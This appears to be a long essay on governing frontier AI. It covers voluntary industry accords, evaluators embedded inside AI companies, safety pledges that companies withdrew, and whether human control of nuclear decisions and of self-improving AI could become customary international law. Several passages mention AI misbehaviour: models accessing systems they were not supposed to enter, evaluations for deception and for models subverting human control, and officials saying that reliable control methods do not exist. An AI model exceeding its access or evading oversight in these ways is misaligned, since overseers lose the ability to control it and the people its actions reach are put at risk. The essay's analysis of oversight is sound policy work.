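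The Accord may still lead to binding rules. According to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. Ball warns that developers who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, and thinks a government or private intermediary should handle the exchange.

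### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The most natural reading of "morally binding" is that the companies have made a promise no court will enforce. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. This was deliberate, since the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

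Governments also make promises to one another that are not legally binding. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states made commitments on borders and human rights but expressly chose not to make the text a treaty. Dissidents in Eastern Europe cited it against their own governments for years. A promise that nobody can enforce in court may therefore still be useful to critics if it is specific enough for them to show when someone has broken it. The Accord is specific enough about hiring an auditor, but hardly specific at all about the quality of the audit.

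"Morally binding" could also describe what the companies owe one another. Each has said publicly that it will bear the cost of these controls, and would have grounds to complain if a competitor did not. But a company that suspected a rival of cheating would have little evidence, because the Accord does not require auditors to publish their findings.

Or the phrase could be a warning that the government will punish a breach politically, for instance by supporting legislation or withholding contracts. The task force, which says failures to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", seems to have something like this in mind. The threat depends on the administration staying interested. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as evidence that the companies were already accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

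Companies could still face legal consequences, because American law already prohibits them from deceiving consumers and investors. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, regulators or shareholders could act on that statement without having to enforce the Accord.

The president's signature also gives the Accord a different status from an ordinary company pledge, because a state has now endorsed the companies' practice. Conclusion 4(3) requires this endorsement before the practice can be relevant to custom. But the United States endorsed it as a voluntary promise and did not say that anyone is legally obliged to keep it.

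### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders could instead examine the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic linked the arrangement to both the Accord and its own September promise.

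The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

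The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Gyges (2026) made this objection in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before Anthropic published the terms. Gyges argued that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. The October terms answer part of this criticism by protecting METR's right to publish, but they do not give METR any power to make Anthropic change course.

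The terms had a serious test within three weeks. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The assessment discloses this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk.

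Readers therefore learned how much was missing, which they would not have learned from an ordinary company report. They still could not check METR's reasoning and had to rely on its judgement. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment nevertheless raised concern outside the company about how close the leading developers were to having AI build its own successors, and some people called for new regulation.

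OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research sent six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, both during training and in use. It also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

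Critics told NPR that this fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

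The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord, which it plausibly does, but did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which the programme does not fulfil. The Accord calls only for an independent evaluator and does not specify how much that evaluator may see. A joint commitment is supposed to raise the standard for the least careful company, but this one also gave OpenAI a respectable reason to do less than Altman had pledged.

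### Promises that companies take back

Altman's pledge shrank within about two months. Anthropic's best-known promise lasted longer. In its 2023 framework, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone. The new framework separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

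Anthropic had several reasons. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind itself unilaterally while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that testing had proved less clear-cut than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had not introduced rules that might have held everyone to the same standard. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular public reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some of the reports. METR has since reviewed several.

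The argument about competitors is serious. If one careful developer stops and four others carry on, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and withdrawing it because pausing would hurt too much shows how little protection it gave. The uncertainty about testing is a better reason for withdrawing the promise, since a rule that nobody can apply restrains no one.

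OpenAI made its restraint depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Both companies have been fairly open about this, which helps outsiders see what has changed but does not prevent further changes.

A statute could stop developers from abandoning their safety promises, but California's SB 53 only sets conditions for doing so. A large developer that drops a promise from its safety framework must now publish the new text and explain the change, and it must follow the old text until it does. To prevent developers from dropping promises, legislators would have to decide what the frameworks must contain. No American law on frontier AI yet sets a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

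### A company drafts the law

Developers have also tried to shape such a law. On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

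They objected to three provisions in particular. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The court requirement matters most if the worst risks are hard to prove in advance. METR had difficulty interpreting some of the evidence even with access to Anthropic's internal systems, and a government lawyer would probably have less access and less time. The requirement is defensible because an official who could block any model at will might use that power against a company the president disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year made this a practical worry. But proof of *imminent* catastrophe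 is a very high standard, and a legislature could protect companies from arbitrary decisions with a lower standard and a quick appeal.

Without licences, anyone could act as an evaluator, and a developer could choose one that asks easy questions. That would leave much of the Accord's weakness in place. Ball's certifiers, by contrast, would need the government's authorisation. Anthropic's choice of METR, which published an uncomfortable assessment within weeks, suggests that it was not looking for an easy evaluator, but a law also has to work for companies that are.

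Companies in many industries draft bills, and legislators often need the help. Frontier developers know more than anyone in Congress about how their models fail, so a law written without them could easily require the wrong tests. But they also have an interest in a law that requires what they already do, because complying would cost them little and might cost a new competitor a great deal. OpenAI published its blueprint, so critics such as the Institute for Security and Technology could examine it in detail. Anthropic's draft received the same scrutiny only because somebody leaked it, and the company agreed to change part of it once the objections were public.

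## Testing proposed rules for frontier AI

An American statute cannot control most of what Chinese developers do, and Congress can repeal it without breaking a promise to anyone abroad. Rules that bind both countries would have to come from a treaty or from custom. Governments have discussed at least three rules that might become customary: humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, outsiders would test the most capable models before release, and humans would keep control of AI that improves itself.

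### Who is specially affected by frontier AI

On 20 November 2026, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" because "there really is no third place" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He came close to claiming special status for the two countries leading the AI race, although the International Law Commission has said that this status does not depend on relative power.

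If the criterion is experience, the United States and China would qualify anyway, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. But which experience is relevant depends on the rule. Britain has as much experience relevant to a rule about testing as almost any state, because its government's AI Security Institute has been testing leading models since 2023.

States in the chip supply chain have a different kind of interest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. A rule limiting chip sales would affect the Netherlands and South Korea more than most states, but they have no comparable stake in a rule about nuclear launch decisions. Most of the best chips are made in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which few governments recognise as a state. Its practice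 might therefore not count at all, even on a rule that affected it more than anyone.

If exposure to harm is the test, the group is much larger. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a November 2026 cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry whose speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Countries with digital public services and few security staff are presumably more exposed than Britain. But if the danger is that humans lose control of AI altogether, every state is exposed, so none is *specially* affected, as Judge Shahabuddeen argued about nuclear weapons.

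The choice can decide whether a rule exists. Suppose 150 states accept as law that outsiders must test the most capable models before release, while China takes no position and the United States objects from the start. Suppose also that a rule needs the support of specially affected states.

| Reading of "specially affected" | Who qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most experience | The United States and China, perhaps Britain | No rule |
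| Most exposed to harm | States with weak defences, or no state in particular | A rule can form, and the United States may be exempt |
| Both sides of the relationship | Developers' home states and the states exposed to their models | No rule |

An American exemption would matter less if the rule required each state to keep untested models off its own market, because American companies would still face the rule in 150 countries, whatever their government thought of it. If the rule instead required each state to make sure its own developers' models were tested, exempting the United States would remove most of the models the rule was meant to cover.

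### What governments signed at the AI summits

Since 2023, governments have held international summits on AI, which provide the best public record of what a wide range of states say about it.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign |
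| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing, but did not say that states had a duty to make them test. A smaller group, which included the United States and Britain but not China, also backed a role for governments in testing new models.

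Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text. Britain objected that it was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. More than 80 countries and organisations backed the New Delhi text, but it was voluntary and much of it concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. Even in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

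None of these texts says that international law requires a state to test or control a frontier model. They show that governments share some concerns, which is useful for any later negotiations, but the texts are very weak evidence of *opinio juris*.

For the same reason, refusing to sign them does not make a state a persistent objector. A state cannot object to a legal rule before anyone has proposed it as law. Kratsios's statement was a legal objection only in the broadest sense. If a rule on testing began to form, the United States would be wise to object to that rule specifically.

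### US–China talks after the autumn summits

Officials from the United States and China, the two main holders of frontier AI capability, also held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Meanwhile, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026).

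By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. The White House had said that the leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS that the working groups set up at the summit could help stop disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

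Trump then rejected working with China on AI, telling reporters on 26 September that he "would rather not integrate" while the United States was so far ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He may have been refusing only to share technology, which would still allow an emergency channel. But he also compared fears about AI to a hoax, and on 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) treated the refusal as covering safety too.

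His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more encouraging. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later the incident channel was still largely undefined, with no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

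In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's remark about joint guardrails came a day later. His two positions are consistent if he wants rules that the two countries make for themselves and no wider body can impose. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

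The incident channel resembles the hypothetical practice of three states warning others before a test, but its alerts could not help form a general rule because they would be confidential. Regular alerts could at most support a particular custom between the United States and China, and only if both came to regard them as legally required.

Trump's changes of position also make his statements weaker evidence, because a state's practice may carry less weight if it varies.

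### The three rules and the two-element test

None of the three candidate rules is customary law yet, though they fail for different reasons.

| Candidate rule | State practice | Acceptance as law | Objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Public promises by several nuclear states, but their command systems are secret | Statements of need or policy, seldom of legal duty | Little to the principle, though the United States and Russia voted against a UN resolution on it | The closest to custom |
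| Outsiders test the most capable models before release | A few governments test models, mostly by agreement with companies | Some national laws require testing, but not because international law does | The United States opposes global regulation | Not custom |
| Humans keep control of AI that improves itself | Almost none | Political statements, including by Britain and China | The United States opposes global regulation | A proposal |

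### Humans decide on nuclear use

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. About sixty countries endorsed comparable wording in September 2024 at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. In November 2024, China accepted a narrower version at a meeting in Lima, where President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment.

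By then Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had made no equally clear commitment. North Korea had gone in nearly the opposite direction with a 2022 law that provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This could mean that officers would carry out a plan prepared in advance, with no machine making the decision, but the law does not promise human control.

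In late 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to keep systems that include AI under human control. Well over a hundred states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia were among the few against. A government can accept a principle and still reject a resolution because of its other clauses, or because it does not want the Assembly to direct its nuclear policy. The American vote therefore does not cancel the Lima statement, but it suggests that the United States preferred to keep the principle as its own policy.

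That distinction is the main obstacle to customary law. The leaders affirmed a *need* for human control, but neither said that international law required it. A president also has reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war regardless of the law, so keeping the promise is weak evidence that a government considers itself legally bound. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike does give something up by making the promise, because an automatic system could retaliate without them. A clear legal commitment from such a government would therefore be unusually good evidence of such a belief.

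The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 may have widened the commitment. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone choosing a target would fall under the first version but probably not the second. A human can also be "involved" without being in control, for instance by approving a recommendation with no time to check it.

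China's account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president also issued a joint statement on reducing nuclear risks. Faisal quotes its declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which the five recognised nuclear powers had already said in 2022. The statement does not settle who may order a launch, but the talks it promises would give Russia a chance to accept the Lima commitment.

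A nuclear state can bind itself by public declaration, without waiting for customary international law to form. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would stop and meant to be bound. By that standard, a state's clear declaration that only a human may order a nuclear strike could create a duty immediately. Bessent's television remarks about an agreement with no published text are much too vague to create such a duty.

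### Outsiders test models before release

A rule on testing has more practice behind it, but governments test for different things.

China comes closest to requiring a test by outsiders. Since August 2023, AI services offered to the public that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Before approving a model for release, officials test it with questions, largely to check its political content. That purpose is very different from finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

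The EU's AI Act lets developers run the required evaluations themselves, and only the voluntary code of practice commits them to bring in outside evaluators. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also makes developers of the largest models assess the models' risks but does not require an outside tester.

Britain and the United States mostly rely on agreements with companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to give it. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires large developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by saying that it did not. The outside audits in the White House Accord are voluntary.

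| Government | Must someone test before release? | Must the tester be an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for many public services | Yes, in practice, mainly for content |
| European Union | Yes, for the most powerful models | No, but the code of practice encourages it |
| South Korea | Yes, for the largest models | No |
| United States | No published federal rule | No, but the Accord encourages outside audits |
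| Britain | No | No, but the government offers to test |

This practice is neither general nor consistent. The differences are larger than those that led the International Court of Justice to reject the ten-mile rule for bays in 1951. A less demanding rule, requiring someone to assess a powerful model for serious risks before release, would come closer to meeting both criteria. The EU and South Korea already require such assessments, and California requires large developers to publish how they assess these risks.

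Even that rule would lack acceptance as law. The EU legislated to protect its own residents and market, and did not claim that international law obliged it to. Similarly, many countries require crash tests for cars, but a government that dropped the requirement would not be breaking customary law. National testing laws would support a customary rule only if governments began telling one another that international law prohibited the release of untested models. The Straits Times report on Bessent's plans for the Shenzhen talks used the phrase "best practices", which suggests advice rather than a legal duty.

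A rule about release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Those may include the systems it uses to build its next model, which the third candidate rule is meant to cover.

### Humans keep control of AI that improves itself

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

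1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The announcement calls for "urgent international agreement" but does not say whether the Compact would be legally binding. The second and third guardrails could become clear duties fairly easily, since someone can check whether a developer reported an incident or gave an expert access. The first guardrail, which concerns self-improving AI, is much harder to turn into a rule.

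*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a letter that Burnham asked Britain's AI Security Institute to publish. In it, the institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current methods have "significant limitations".

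If the first guardrail requires developers to guarantee a result, no leading developer can comply today, and states would have to ban further development or ignore the rule. If it only requires developers to make a reasonable effort, almost every developer will say it already does. A workable rule would have to fall between the two, perhaps by limiting how much of its own research an AI may run without human approval. Nobody has proposed such a limit as international law.

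Practice is also moving away from the rule. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. Customary law depends on how governments respond, and so far none has told a developer to stop on the ground that international law requires human control. Their silence does not make automated AI research lawful either, because no state has claimed a legal right to it that others could accept.

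There was no settled international reaction five days after the announcement, but the main holders of frontier AI had recently stated their views. Burnham's core principle is that humans must "always retain control" over AI systems. Eleven days earlier, according to Xinhua, Xi had asked that AI "always remains under human control". The wording is almost the same, so China would find it awkward to reject the principle, though it could still object to independent experts inspecting Chinese developers.

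Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day he said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He might accept a short Compact with no enforcement, particularly if China had already agreed to it.

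The G20 is a promising place to start a rule because it includes both states with frontier developers and many without them. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together cover 96 UN member states, or about half the UN. But its declarations are not legally binding, and it works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or insist on weaker wording. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Governments' comments on the details of those standards will be better evidence of their legal views than a general endorsement of human control.

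### A duty that may already apply

Customary international law may restrain governments even if all three proposals fail. It requires states to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm to other states. This duty developed from a case about a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farms across the border in Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct.

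In later cases, mostly about the environment, the International Court of Justice explained what the duty involves:

1. A state has to consider whether a planned activity risks significant harm across a border.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must make sure that someone assesses it before the activity begins.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the states that might be affected.
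4. The state must then take reasonable measures to prevent the harm, including by regulating private companies and checking that they comply.

Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires a serious effort, and a state that takes every reasonable precaution has met it even if harm follows.

For AI, the duty would require the United States to find out whether a developer's next model might, for example, break into hospital systems in other countries. If the risk were significant, the government would have to make the developer reduce it. Because the duty formed long ago, applying it to AI would not need new state practice, and the United States could not escape it by becoming a persistent objector.

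In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court accepted that what due diligence requires of a state depends partly on its capabilities. The United States would therefore have to do more under this duty because of its greater expertise and control over developers, even though the doctrine of specially affected states might give it a larger say in making new rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models accessed systems they were not supposed to enter. Britain's AI Security Institute has said publicly that reliable control methods do not exist. Each such warning makes it harder for governments to argue that a later disaster was unforeseeable.

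The main legal objection is that the duty may not cover this kind of harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm caused through "physical consequences". That might include an AI model causing an explosion at a chemical plant, but probably not one emptying bank accounts or spreading false rumours. The International Court of Justice set out a broader principle in 1949, that a state must not knowingly let others misuse its territory. This principle isn't limited to physical harm, but it applies only if the state knew of the misuse, and governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace.

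That disagreement is a fair reason for caution, but it should not be decisive. The older laws of war applied to nuclear weapons even though the weapons were new. A state that thinks AI is an exception to a general duty should have to explain why, at least where the damage is physical.

It is also often unclear which state has the duty. A company in California might train a model, run it in a data centre in the Gulf and sell access to a criminal in a third country. Each state controls part of the activity and could reasonably be expected to act on that part. With open-weight models, the developer's home state can act only before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. That makes early assessment more important, but also makes it harder to prove later that the release, rather than the criminal, caused the damage.

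The duty would not make any of the three candidate rules law in its current form. It could require a risk assessment before the release of a dangerous model, which is close to the less demanding version of the testing rule. But in its 2010 ruling on a pulp mill on the border between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court left each state to decide what an environmental assessment should contain. By analogy, a government could let a developer assess its own model. The duty also covers only harm to others, so it would not prohibit self-improving AI merely because humans had lost some control of it.

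A state that suffered harm would struggle to bring a case, since neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. But the General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion by majority vote, as it did on nuclear weapons and climate change. Although the opinion would not be binding, it could establish whether the duty covers AI. The states without frontier developers have enough votes to request one.

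## Whether rules made by a few can be legitimate

If the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about AI, governments would learn what the law requires, but not whether they have good reason to accept that law. In Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

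A rule is legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it, apart from fear or advantage. Nineteenth-century international law failed this test. It let European states acquire African territory by conquest, or by treaties that local rulers often could not read, and the people who lived there had no good reason to accept that law. But a legitimate rule does not have to be perfectly just. People can accept a tax they think unfair if a legislature they can vote out enacted it properly.

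### Four standards for judging a rule

Theorists of global rules usually ask both how a rule came about and what it does. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, take this approach to AI, with democracy and justice as the ideals for judging procedures and outcomes. Four more specific standards are useful here:

- Consent: the states subject to the rule agreed to it.
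- A say: the people it affects could influence it.
- Good results: it leaves people better off than they would otherwise be.
- Accountability: someone can find out what the rule-makers are doing and make them answer for it.

In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane combined most of these in an account of institutions such as the World Trade Organization. They did not think state consent was enough, since many governments do not represent their people, and a weak state may agree to a rule because staying outside would harm it too much. They also thought worldwide democracy was not feasible.

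Buchanan and Keohane proposed that a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights and follow its own declared procedures. It should also provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and not do much worse than a feasible alternative. It should give outsiders enough information to judge its performance and challenge its goals. Customary rules do badly on this last requirement, because no office is responsible for them or has to report on how they are working.

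The second standard is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular if it means those *actually* affected. If the United States lets a company release a dangerous model, people in Kenya may suffer, but if it forbids the release, they will not. So nobody could know whether Kenyans should have a vote until the decision had been made.

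Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most subjects means nearly everyone in the world. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, he considered substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. The existing duty to prevent cross-border harm is one such limit, so it matters more than its modest legal requirements suggest.

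### The argument against rules made by a few

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in July that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The argument behind this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A binding rule needs a justification that those it binds could accept.
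2. Rules made by capability holders give other states no effective say.
3. Those other states bear much of the risk.
4. Therefore such rules lack legitimacy.

The conclusion follows only if a rule's results cannot justify it to those who had no say in making it, which the argument does not show. Buchanan and Keohane's account gives results some weight but also requires consent and openness.

The argument also conflates being bound by a rule with being affected by it. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind Kenya, although Kenya might suffer if the treaty was too weak. A customary rule could bind Kenya even if its government had said nothing while the rule was forming. The first premise therefore applies directly to custom, but an objection to a two-state treaty has to rely mainly on the third premise.

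### Whether the right to object is a say

One objection to the second premise is that any government can protest while a customary rule is forming. If enough of them protest, no general rule forms, and a government that objects persistently is not bound by a rule that forms anyway. On this view, a government that stays silent has chosen not to use the influence it had.

Many governments have had few chances to influence international AI rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Natorski (2025) likewise writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant efforts. A government that wants influence also needs lawyers who follow the subject, and it may not want to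 annoy a country that supplies its chips or aid.

The right to object also helps capability holders much more than states that fear harm from the technology. Objecting exempts a state from a duty, which is what a capability holder usually wants. A state that fears harm needs other states to be bound, and its own exemption doesn't bind them. Suppose a customary rule allowed developers to release any model that their own government had approved. Even if Kenya objected from the beginning and never accepted the rule, criminals could still use an approved model to attack Kenyan banks.

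Even so, the second premise is too strong as a claim about custom. A large majority can stop the few from turning their preferences into general law if it objects openly. It has much less influence over a confidential agreement, an export licence or a company's decision to release a model. Custom has many faults, but it gives outsiders more say than most other ways capability holders make rules.

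### Expertise and compliance

Capability holders can answer the first premise by saying they already have a justification others should accept. They know what their models can do, and a rule about frontier models achieves nothing unless they follow it. A hundred governments without a frontier developer might agree on a test that measures the wrong thing, and the developers might ignore it.

The holders have technical knowledge, and the rules need their compliance, but neither fact justifies letting them make the rules alone. Technical knowledge helps in designing a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it does not settle how much added risk of an epidemic is acceptable in return for better medicines, or who should bear that risk. An engineer in San Francisco has no more authority on those questions than a health minister in Dhaka. The need for compliance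 means that the holders must agree to a rule, but it doesn't rule out requiring other countries or groups to agree as well.

Including more states does have a drawback. Song Haitao, who runs a Shanghai AI institute and sits on the UN's scientific panel, said in Geneva that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to a report for China's state news agency (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A government that cannot evaluate a model will struggle to tell a good testing rule from a bad one. That is a reason to fund training and shared testing facilities. If the holders instead use it to justify excluding such governments, the gap is likely to persist.

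### When a narrow rule beats none

The third premise can support the opposite conclusion. If states without the technology bear much of the risk, they have a lot to gain from any rule that reduces it, whoever wrote the rule.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries had little part in the talks, although fallout had been landing on them too. France and China refused to join and went on testing above ground for years. But the three countries that had tested the most stopped contaminating the air, and people everywhere were better off.

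The 1963 treaty also shows how a narrow rule can be better than no rule and still take the place of a better one. It allowed underground tests, which all three countries could carry out, and it calmed the public alarm that had been pushing them towards a complete ban. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force. Buchanan and Keohane's standard covers this problem because it requires comparing an institution with the feasible alternatives as well as with having no institution.

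The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That favours starting with whatever agreement the capable states will accept instead of waiting for a wider one, provided they agree to reopen it.

A rule on a narrow subject can still include many countries. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to a high-level Security Council meeting that governments start with limited agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A 1972 convention already bans developing such weapons by any means, so the new agreement would add little law, but it might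 add some way of checking compliance, which the convention lacks. Every state could also help make the agreement, so most of the argument against rules made by a few would not apply.

How much say other states need therefore depends on what a rule would do to them:

| What the rule does | Example | What it costs other states |
|---|---|---|
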